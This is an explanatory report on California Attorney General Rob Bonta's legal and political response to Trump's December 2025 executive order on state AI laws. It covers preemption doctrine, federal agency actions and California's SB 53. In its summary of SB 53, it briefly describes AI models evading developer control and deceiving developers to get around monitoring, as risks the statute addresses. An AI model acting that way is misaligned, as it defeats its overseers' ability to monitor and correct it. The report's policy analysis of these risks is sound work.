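# Rob Bonta's response to Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

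## The executive order and the California laws it put at risk

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to counter the growing body of state laws regulating artificial intelligence. He set up a team of federal lawyers to sue states over those laws and told federal agencies to look for ways to withhold grants from states that keep them. California had the most at stake. The Markup reported in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), published on the day of the signing, that California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is responsible for defending those laws. He condemned the order, said he would sue only once there was an action to challenge, and continued to enforce state law.

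Bonta, a Democrat and former state legislator, has been California's attorney general since 2021. He is the state's chief lawyer and answers to its voters, not to the governor. He runs the California Department of Justice, which is separate from the US Justice Department. His lawyers normally defend California statutes against lawsuits seeking to strike them down, including suits by the federal government. They also investigate and sue companies that break state law. At the end of September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November, alleging that it had tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the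 office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Only his office can seek penalties under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, which is probably the state law most exposed to the order.

### Preemption, and what an executive order can do

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law displaces, or "preempts", a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find preemption that Congress didn't spell out if nobody could obey both laws at once, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left states no room to regulate it. A federal agency's regulations can also preempt state law, but only if Congress has given the agency power over the matter.

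Trump can use an executive order to direct the federal officials who work under him, such as by sending lawyers to court or having the Commerce Department write a report, but he cannot use one to repeal a California statute. A week after the signing, the law firm ZwillGen advised in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress steps in. The order's wording fits that reading. Under Section 1, the administration must work with Congress to replace 50 "discordant" state standards with a "minimally burdensome national standard," and the rest of the order is a stopgap until then. Congress had already declined to bar state AI laws by the time Trump signed the order.

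### What Trump ordered

Section 3 gave the US attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws at odds with federal policy. Section 2 defines that policy as American AI dominance through light national regulation. The task force also needs a legal ground for a challenge, because being at odds with a president's policy does not make a state law invalid. Trump suggested three: that the law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful" in the US attorney general's judgment.

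Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, as well as laws to refer to the task force. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Being listed would not void a law, but other parts of the order, including its funding provisions, depend on the list.

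The Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program (BEAD) pays states to bring high-speed internet to places that lack it. Section 5 required Commerce to issue a notice within 90 days making states with laws on the onerous list ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, roughly what remains once a state has covered the cost of building networks. This restriction was to apply "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which leaves its scope unclear.

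Section 5 also applies beyond broadband. Every federal agency must review its discretionary grants, which it has some latitude to award or refuse, and determine whether it may attach AI conditions to them. A state could satisfy such a condition by not enacting a conflicting AI law. A state that already has one, as California arguably does, would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it for the duration of the grant. If the agreement covered SB 53, Bonta's office could not enforce that law. The wording also covers any law the task force has "challenged", so a federal lawsuit could put a state's grants in question before a judge had ruled on it.

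In sections 6 and 7, Trump gave tasks to two agencies that might already have some power to preempt state laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks, must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It has 90 days to do so, starting when Commerce publishes the list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The theory is that a state that makes a company's model give a less accurate answer is making the company deceive its customers, which federal law forbids.

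Section 8 directs two White House advisers, one for AI and crypto and the other for science and technology, to draft a recommendation for legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. The section sets no deadline. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The list of exemptions also includes "other topics as shall be determined".

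These exemptions limit only what the two advisers may recommend to Congress. Sections 3 to 7 contain nothing similar, so the task force can sue over a child-safety law and Commerce can list one. ZwillGen's summary therefore overstates the exemptions when it describes child safety protections as carved out of "federal preemption efforts" in general. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, released by Governor Gavin Newsom's office on the day of the signing, counted child-safety and self-harm protocols among the state laws under threat, along with laws on frontier models, sexually explicit deepfakes, performers' digital likenesses and AI-generated robocalls. Much of the release is political invective, but the order's text supports its claim that child-safety laws are at risk, even if a suit over one is unlikely.

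Trump singled out only one state law, and it was Colorado's. Section 1 complains that a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force AI models to produce false results in order to avoid different treatment of, or effects on, protected groups. No California law appears anywhere in the order. Still, the phrase about compelling developers to disclose or report information is a fair description of what SB 53 does, and of AB 2013, the California law that makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data. (Whether either law violates the First Amendment is a separate question.)

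### What the agencies delivered

The US attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the order's deadline, in a short memo to all Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The US attorney general or a designee chairs it, and the associate attorney general is vice chair. Its members come from the offices of the deputy and associate attorneys general, the Solicitor General's office, which represents the government in the Supreme Court, and the Civil Division, which handles much of the government's other civil litigation. The memo repeats the order's grounds for suing but does not name any state or law as a target or mention a budget or number of staff.

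Axios reported on 24 April, in *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), that agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced three steps due on 11 March, including the Commerce list and the FTC statement. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) on 22 June that only the US Justice Department had met its deadline. Commerce had still not published its list, which Jung said left the FCC "in limbo". No list appears to have been published since.

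The broadband notice was late, officially because the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs BEAD, needed more time to review comments and hear from state broadband officials. Its head gave that explanation on 6 March, when NTIA still had to issue guidance on about $21 billion of the program's money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On 3 September, NTIA issued a notice directing some of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service but had not been eligible for bidding the year before. The next day, it said that more guidance on non-deployment money was not coming right away, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The order ties ineligibility to laws that Commerce has identified as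 onerous, so until Commerce identifies some, it is hard to see which states the bar could apply to.

The FTC acted late but got further than Commerce. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a proposed policy statement until 31 July (FTC, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained that, under the proposal, the agency would treat it as deceptive for a company to steer its system's outputs toward undisclosed ends, including ideological ones, when users reasonably expect something else. The proposal also addresses preemption, again using Colorado's law as its example, and describes that law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already repealed the law by 13 July, when *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) covered the proposal.

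No final FTC statement was known as of early December. A final statement would explain how the FTC interprets its statute but would not have the force of a regulation. It would also apply to little in SB 53, because that law covers what developers disclose and does not prescribe what their models tell users.

In March 2026 the White House released its legislative proposal, a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Jung saw this as a shift in strategy from the agencies to Congress, the one branch that can preempt broadly. In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would block state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years after enactment. It would still allow generally applicable state laws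 and those governing how people deploy and use AI. SB 53 targets the companies that develop the most advanced models, so a bill in that form would threaten it far more directly than anything the agencies had produced. But Jung described Congress as gridlocked, with House Democrats already resisting the draft.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, eight days before the task force existed. Its author was State Senator Scott Wiener, and the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as its sponsors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the law the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency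 of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties. The law does not cover a start-up that builds an application on someone else's model.

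Much of SB 53 turns on "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed type:

- the model gives expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
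- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must write and publish a framework explaining how it handles these risks. It must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model capable of catastrophe, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

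Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Developers must also give the state some information that is not published. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to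 get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report such dangers to regulators or to their employer, and they can sue if they suffer retaliation (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law largely lets companies decide which safety measures to promise in their published frameworks. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only Bonta, as state attorney general, can sue to recover the penalty.

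Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then comply with SB 53's incident-reporting rules by following the federal ones.

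## What Bonta said and what he threatened

Bonta had been arguing against federal preemption of state AI laws for about seven months when Trump signed the order. Until then his main opponents were in Congress, where Republicans twice tried to preempt those laws by statute before Trump told his agencies to attempt preemption. Bonta wrote letters opposing the congressional efforts because a state can't sue to stop a bill.

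### The two failed attempts in Congress

In May 2025, House Republicans added a 10-year ban on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. Forty state attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to drop it, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. The group included Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia. It called halting all state action "irresponsible" while Congress was failing to act. Bonta said separately, "I strongly oppose any effort to block states" from making and enforcing common-sense rules. The ban threatened California laws well outside frontier AI, such as one that requires health care providers to tell patients when they are dealing with an AI.

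Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later co-wrote the June 2026 draft bill, defended the ban. The same package gave the federal government $500 million to adopt AI, and Obernolte thought it "nonsensical" to spend that money while letting "1,000 different pending bills" in state legislatures become law. He argued that no agency working in every state could comply with them all.

Bonta tried again once the bill reached the Senate. On 23 June, he and his counterparts from five other states asked senators to strike the ban (Hayek, 2025, *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. It is hard to say how much the letters contributed. CalMatters, a California politics news outlet, attributed the defeat partly to fears for a Tennessee law that protects country musicians and for state laws against child sexual abuse material.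 In a Republican Senate, those concerns probably mattered more than a California Democrat's objections.

The idea returned in November, when Trump asked Congress to block state AI laws through the National Defense Authorization Act, according to The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025). Congress passes that defense bill every year, which makes it an attractive place to attach unrelated measures. A draft of Trump's executive order leaked on 19 November, and the administration might have issued it as early as 21 November, according to *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025).

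Bonta wrote to the four party leaders in Congress on 21 November. His letter (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) deals only with the defense bill, not the draft order. It contains his clearest request to Washington, that any federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling". Congress would then set minimum protections and California could keep its stricter ones, which a ceiling would override.

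Bonta argued that state rules don't hold back the industry, pointing out that California had passed the country's first comprehensive privacy law and was still home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies. This is reasonable evidence that companies can tolerate a good deal of state regulation, but it shows little about the effects of SB 53, which was not yet in force. Bonta also didn't address the cost of complying with many different state laws at once, which was the main complaint of Obernolte and later of Trump.

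On 25 November he joined a second letter against the defense bill provision, this time with a coalition of 36 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. The coalition included officials from conservative states such as Idaho, Louisiana and Mississippi. His comments in *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) focused on deepfake scams, chatbots that engage in sexual roleplay with children, and AI outputs that drive people toward self-harm. These are easier subjects for a bipartisan coalition than catastrophic risk.

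Bonta also said there that he welcomed efforts by Congress to address AI's risks, but that states must keep the right to protect their residents "while those efforts are ongoing". The floor he called for in his letter four days earlier would leave states free to go further even after Congress had acted, so this phrase doesn't mean he would accept preemption once Congress passed a law.

Congress deleted the preemption language from the defense bill in December, according to *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, by the law firm Cohen Seglias. Trump signed the order days later.

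### "We don't sue until there's action"

In his statement on the signing, Bonta called the order the administration's third attempt to limit what states can do about AI's "chilling risks", presumably counting the 10-year ban and the defense bill as the other two. *Trump goes to war with states over AI* (Northey and Clark, 2025) quotes him as saying that Trump was trying to stop "red states and blue states alike" from adopting commonsense protections, and that California would "respond as appropriate", which was not a promise to sue.

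The next day, 12 December, reporters in Sacramento asked Bonta whether he would sue, and he said it was too early to decide. The order's direction and purpose raised "great concerns and flags", he said, but "we don't sue until there's action that we can take". He added that such action sometimes comes with the order and sometimes later. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) called this a "measured stance" and noted that his office had already sued the administration 49 times that year.

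That is about one suit for every week of Trump's second term, so Bonta was not delaying out of a general reluctance to sue Trump. He more likely waited because of a legal doctrine called ripeness, although he did not use the word. Federal courts decide concrete disputes, and a claim is not ripe if it rests on events that may never happen. Judges usually consider whether they can settle the legal question on the existing facts and how much waiting would harm the party suing.

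California would have struggled on both counts in December 2025. Trump had told federal officials to study state laws, list some of them, draft policies and bring lawsuits, but none of those officials had yet done anything to California. For the state to lose broadband money, Commerce would have to put a California law on its list, issue the funding notice, and then withhold a particular sum. A judge could not have known which law Commerce would object to, how much money was involved, or what authority the department would claim for withholding it. Waiting also did California little legal harm, since its AI laws remained in force and Bonta could keep enforcing them.

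Some executive orders give states grounds to sue on the day they are signed. On the first day of his second term, Trump signed one to end birthright citizenship for some children born in the United States. Bonta "immediately went to court" and won several rulings blocking it, according to *Defending, Protecting, Delivering* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office's review of the year. That order specified whose citizenship agencies had to stop recognizing and from what date, so a court could see who would be harmed and how. Trump's AI order left the equivalent decisions to Commerce and the other agencies.

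### What would give California a case

A funding decision would probably be the clearest trigger. Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* (2025) predicted that Commerce would send letters telling states with laws on its list that they were ineligible for non-deployment funds. Such a letter to California, or a grant offer that required the state to stop enforcing SB 53, would identify the law at issue and the money lost.

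In 2025, Bonta's office successfully challenged the Trump administration's attempts to attach immigration enforcement conditions to unrelated grants for homeland security, transportation and crime victims. It also won a preliminary injunction, which blocks an action while a lawsuit continues, against a federal directive withholding money for electric vehicle chargers. These cases suggest the kind of "action" Bonta had in mind, though they don't settle whether funding conditions tied to state AI laws would be lawful.

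CalMatters put California's potential broadband funding at $1.8 billion. The order directly threatened less than that, because the state had already committed much of the money to specific projects and the order bars only non-deployment funds. A year after Bonta said he would wait, he still had no grounds to sue over the funding because Commerce had not issued its list.

Bonta's legal options would differ for the order's other steps. If the FCC adopted a rule that displaced SB 53, California could challenge it as a final decision with legal effect. A place on Commerce's list or an FTC policy statement would be harder to sue over, because neither would void a state law by itself. If the task force sued California, Bonta would defend the state and could make most of his arguments without filing his own suit.

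Waiting to sue has a drawback that ripeness doctrine largely ignores. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, warned that the order would frighten states away from protecting their residents "even if everything is overturned". He told LAist, in *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, that the uncertainty was the point of the order. An early lawsuit might have reassured nervous legislators elsewhere. But if a judge had dismissed it as premature, the administration could have presented the dismissal as a victory, even without a ruling on whether the order was lawful. In California, though, CalMatters found that the legislature's enthusiasm for regulating AI had hardly faded.

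### Harsher words from other Californians

Governor Gavin Newsom was much less restrained than Bonta. In a statement his office released on the day of the signing, he accused Trump and David Sacks, the president's AI and crypto adviser, of "running a con" and said Trump was trying to enrich himself and his associates. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has written several AI bills, called the order "a dangerous attack on states' constitutional authority". State Senator Josh Becker said Trump's attacks on state AI rules "literally put lives at risk" (Office of State Senator Josh Becker, *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order*, 2025).

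Becker also said the order would "sow massive confusion in the industry". He had co-authored a law on AI companion chatbots that was due to take effect in January. Much of it concerned children, but other parts did not, and he told KQED that he didn't know whether the order affected it. His uncertainty helps explain Bonta's caution. If a co-author of the law could not tell whether the administration would target it, Bonta would have had trouble showing a court that the administration was about to do so.

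The most explicit threat of a lawsuit came from Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. If the administration tried to enforce the order, he said in Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*, "we will see them in court". His tone differed from Bonta's, but he set much the same condition, that the administration would have to act first. Bonta, not Wiener, controls the state's lawyers.

Much of the expectation that California would sue quickly came from people other than Bonta. KQED wrote that observers widely expected legal challenges. Hari Osofsky, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Northey and Clark that she expected federal suits against state AI laws and "state countersuits in the coming weeks". The law firm Kelley Drye came closer to Bonta's position in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, advising that states could be expected to litigate if the task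 force targeted them or an agency claimed the power to preempt their laws. Bonta had committed only to responding, defending California's laws, and considering a lawsuit once there was something to sue over.

### His position since the order

On 18 December 2025, Bonta announced that he had joined 23 attorneys general in a letter to the FCC. In September, before the order, the commission had asked for comments on whether state AI laws might be interfering with telecommunications services. Bonta could respond without the ripe dispute that a lawsuit requires. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), he called the inquiry "a dangerous overreach" and repeated, almost word for word, his May statement opposing efforts to block state regulation. By the end of December his office had filed 52 suits against the administration,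 but its review of the year lists none over the AI order.

He applied the same "floor, not a ceiling" argument to privacy in 2026. On 2 June he led a coalition of 18 attorneys general and state agencies against the SECURE Data Act, a federal bill that would replace California's privacy law with weaker protections, according to *Attorney General Bonta Leads Coalition in Opposing Federal Legislation* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

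Two days later, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft AI bill, with its three-year bar on state laws aimed at developing AI models. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. These federal duties make the draft harder to oppose than the 2025 ban. The attorneys general had complained then that Congress was stopping the states while doing nothing itself, and that complaint would be much weaker against this bill. By Bonta's own stricter test, the draft would still be a ceiling, because California could not impose stronger duties on model development for three years.

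He does support some federal legislation. On 4 November 2026 he joined a coalition of 45 attorneys general in backing the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026) emphasized that this version would let states continue their own work to protect children.

His principle therefore seems not to have changed since November 2025, though he has gone from defending California's AI laws to seeking more of them. Around 1 December 2026, two weeks after suing OpenAI, he and a state senator introduced a bill to slow the development of AI and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If California enacts such "speed limits", the House draft would probably stop the state from enforcing them.

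## Whether the federal government can override California's AI laws

### The case for one national standard

Trump gave three reasons for the order in its opening section, as printed in the Federal Register. He argued that a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also argued that some state laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders", which the Constitution limits. Behind all three reasons is a worry that American companies can't win a race against foreign rivals under "cumbersome regulation".

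Northey and Clark reported that Trump said at the signing that if developers needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you can forget it", and that one hostile state would be enough to stop them. By July 2025, 38 states had adopted about 100 AI laws. In a letter to the Commerce Department, released by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, members of Congress who backed the order argued that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many of AI's risks, so special state rules add cost for little benefit.

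The industry's most careful version of the argument came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Writing for the firm in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that Congress should govern the national market for AI models while states police harmful uses, such as fraud, within their borders. They said that large companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety protocols, but a start-up without a general counsel has to take the money and staff from its product. They cited a study of Europe's privacy law which found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. They also argued that a duty to assess catastrophic harms could make AI less safe by distracting small developers from routine problems that affect more people.

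Much of this criticism doesn't apply to SB 53. California doesn't require anyone to get approval for a model, and the duty to publish a safety framework applies only to large developers. But the patchwork complaint still has some merit for those companies, because two sensible disclosure laws with different definitions and deadlines cost more to follow than one, and every further state that passes its own version adds to that cost.

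### Whether an order can preempt state law without a statute

Trump's order doesn't claim to void any state law directly. If the administration wanted to go further, its best precedent would probably be *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California disclosure law because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. California had required insurers to reveal policies they sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, while the president was settling Holocaust-era claims through agreements with European governments. The administration could argue that SB 53 is also a California disclosure law and that it interferes with the country's competition with China.

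The comparison is weak because *Garamendi* depended on agreements with foreign governments, and Trump has no such agreements that SB 53 would interfere with. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the closer case. President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican nationals convicted in the United States. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court held that the president could not turn a treaty obligation into binding domestic law by memorandum.

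California's position has support well outside the state. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress could. Pat Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law School, told Northey and Clark that no federal law "categorically preempts the states in this arena". The federal case on this point is very weak, which is why the order relies on lawsuits, agencies and money.

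### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts have long read that power as also limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This implied limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy divide it into three principles. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to help its own. It may not impose burdens on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test known as *Pike* balancing after a 1970 case. And it may not control commerce that takes place entirely outside its borders.

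Discrimination can be the easiest of these to prove, but Perault and Ramaswamy concede that few AI bills discriminate openly. SB 53 applies the same rules to a developer in San Francisco and one in Seattle, and many of the companies it covers are Californian.

The federal argument therefore depends on how much of a burden state laws impose and how far they reach. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state's rule about how it develops that model applies everywhere. Perault and Ramaswamy objected to New York's RAISE Act on this ground while the bill awaited the governor's decision, because it would compel a company in Seattle or Austin to publish information about safety practices carried out entirely in those cities. They added that a developer who releases a model openly can't realistically keep it out of one state.

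California's answer starts with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever farmers raised them. The state imports nearly all its pork, so the law's costs fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. The producers estimated that the law would raise costs by 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway, and no justice accepted the producers' main theory, that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it effectively controls business in other states.

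The justices split much more closely over *Pike* balancing. Four found that the producers had failed to allege a substantial burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought they had alleged one, but voted for California because she didn't believe judges could weigh economic costs against a moral objection to cruelty. The four dissenters would have sent the case back for a lower court to do the weighing. Perault and Ramaswamy incorrectly write that a majority found the burden insufficient and that the dissenters would have invalidated the law.

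That split gives the administration a possible argument. A judge who shared Barrett's view might be willing to weigh SB 53's benefits against its compliance costs, because the law is meant to prevent deaths and large financial losses, which are easier to compare with those costs than a moral objection is. But the law's aims also help California, because preventing mass casualties is about as weighty a local benefit as a state can claim.

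The options for complying also differ from those in *Ross*, where the Court noted that farmers could set aside part of their operations for California or leave the state's market. A developer could in theory withdraw a model from California, but it can't easily train a separate one for Californians. However, SB 53 doesn't require a separate model or prescribe how to train the existing one.

Lower courts still apply the rule against states regulating beyond their borders. In 2025 the federal appeals court covering Minnesota struck down that state's drug-pricing law because it controlled sales between companies outside Minnesota. The decision doesn't bind federal courts in California, and fixing the price of an out-of-state sale intrudes more directly than requiring a company to publish a document. Experts told Northey and Clark that the current Supreme Court is also generally sympathetic to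 states setting their own rules, even burdensome ones.

The task force would have to make this case separately for each law. In an article for the Washington Legal Foundation, Jung cautions that such lawsuits are likely to be long and complex. Jung, who favors a federal framework, also expects the US Justice Department to have a harder time in cases it brings alone than in cases where a company has already sued.

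### The FCC and the FTC

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the governing case on preemption by agencies, the Supreme Court stopped the FCC from overriding state rules on how telephone companies depreciate their equipment. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone preempt a state's valid laws, unless Congress grants it that power.

The FCC might have power to override state AI laws under Section 253(a) of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which bars state rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service or have that effect. The FCC cited this section in its September 2025 inquiry into state AI laws. The section could apply to a narrow class of them. For example, a telephone company would have a plausible complaint if a state banned the software the company used to manage its network.

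According to the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta and the other attorneys general who wrote to the FCC that December argued that the notice was too vague to lead to agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. They also argued that the FCC can't preempt state laws about "information services" such as AI because it has no authority over those services. The FCC could fix the vagueness with a specific proposal, but the lack of authority is a more lasting problem because federal law distinguishes between carrying a customer's message unchanged, which is telecommunications, and generating or processing information, which is what a chatbot does.

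Bonta has already won a similar argument. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the federal appeals court for California let the state enforce its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic over others. The court held that when the FCC classified broadband as an information service, it gave up its power to impose such rules and therefore its power to preempt state ones. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* also cites a 2016 case in which an appeals court overturned the FCC's attempt to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-owned broadband.

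The FTC has a stronger starting point because it clearly has authority over deception by AI companies. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC maintains that complying with a state law does not excuse steering a model in a way that deceives consumers.

On 31 July 2026 Bonta and 20 other attorneys general asked the FTC to drop the proposal, in a letter led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026). None of the conservative states that had joined his November 2025 letter to Congress signed this one. The coalition cited the *Louisiana* case and the FTC's concession that its statute "does not expressly preempt state law". It argued that only Congress or the courts can decide that a state law is preempted.

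The attorneys general also disputed the idea that a model has a natural, neutral output that states distort. Developers choose the training data and then adjust the model's behavior, for example to stop it from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. They argued that consumers expect products to comply with the law, so adjusting a hiring tool to avoid illegal discrimination doesn't deceive anyone.

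The letter is right that a policy statement can't preempt state law by itself, but a company could still ask a court to find that a particular state law conflicts with the FTC Act, and cite the statement in support. However, the proposal also concedes that a company may avoid deception by telling users truthfully what its model aims to do. If disclosure is enough, a company can usually comply with both state and federal law, which would weaken its claim of a conflict.

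Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) suggests that the FTC could fall back on arguing that a state law obstructs the purpose of federal law by pressuring developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. This argument is more flexible than claiming that nobody can obey both laws, but it depends on the FTC's broad idea of what counts as distortion. Arnold & Porter also notes that state laws requiring transparency or risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure to users.

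### Withholding broadband money and other grants

The federal government can attach conditions to the money it offers states, even on matters it could not regulate directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. But the Court also said that Congress must state a condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting, that the condition must relate to the purpose of the money, and that the offer can't be so large that it amounts to compulsion. The Court found compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, risked losing funds worth more than 10% of an average state's budget.

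Trump's lawyers seem to have written the broadband provision with *Dole* in mind. It requires the funding notice to describe how fragmented AI rules threaten BEAD networks and the AI applications that will run on them. A commentator quoted in an article reposted on longform.social read this as an attempt to connect the condition to the program's purpose. The connection is thin, because requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework has no obvious effect on whether a contractor can lay rural broadband cable.

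California's better argument is that Congress never imposed the condition. The 2021 infrastructure law that created BEAD divides the money among states largely by formula and lists permitted uses, such as building networks and helping people get online. It also lets the head of NTIA approve other uses needed for the program's goals. The administration's strongest textual point is that this gives NTIA real discretion over how states spend leftover money. But discretion over uses does not obviously include the power to exclude a state because of its AI laws. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the federal appeals court covering California ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without authorization from Congress.

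Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Northey and Clark that the president may not change grant conditions "after the fact", and California joined BEAD years before the order. That objection wouldn't apply to new discretionary grants, which the state could refuse. For those grants, the dispute would be over whether the statute behind each one allows an AI condition.

It is not yet clear how much BEAD funding California could lose, but the maximum is the $1.8 billion reported by CalMatters. Nationally, BEAD had about $21 billion left in September 2026, in addition to roughly $18.2 billion of planned spending on networks, according to Broadband Breakfast. If California's money were split in the same proportion, a little under $1 billion would be at risk, though the state's actual split may differ substantially.

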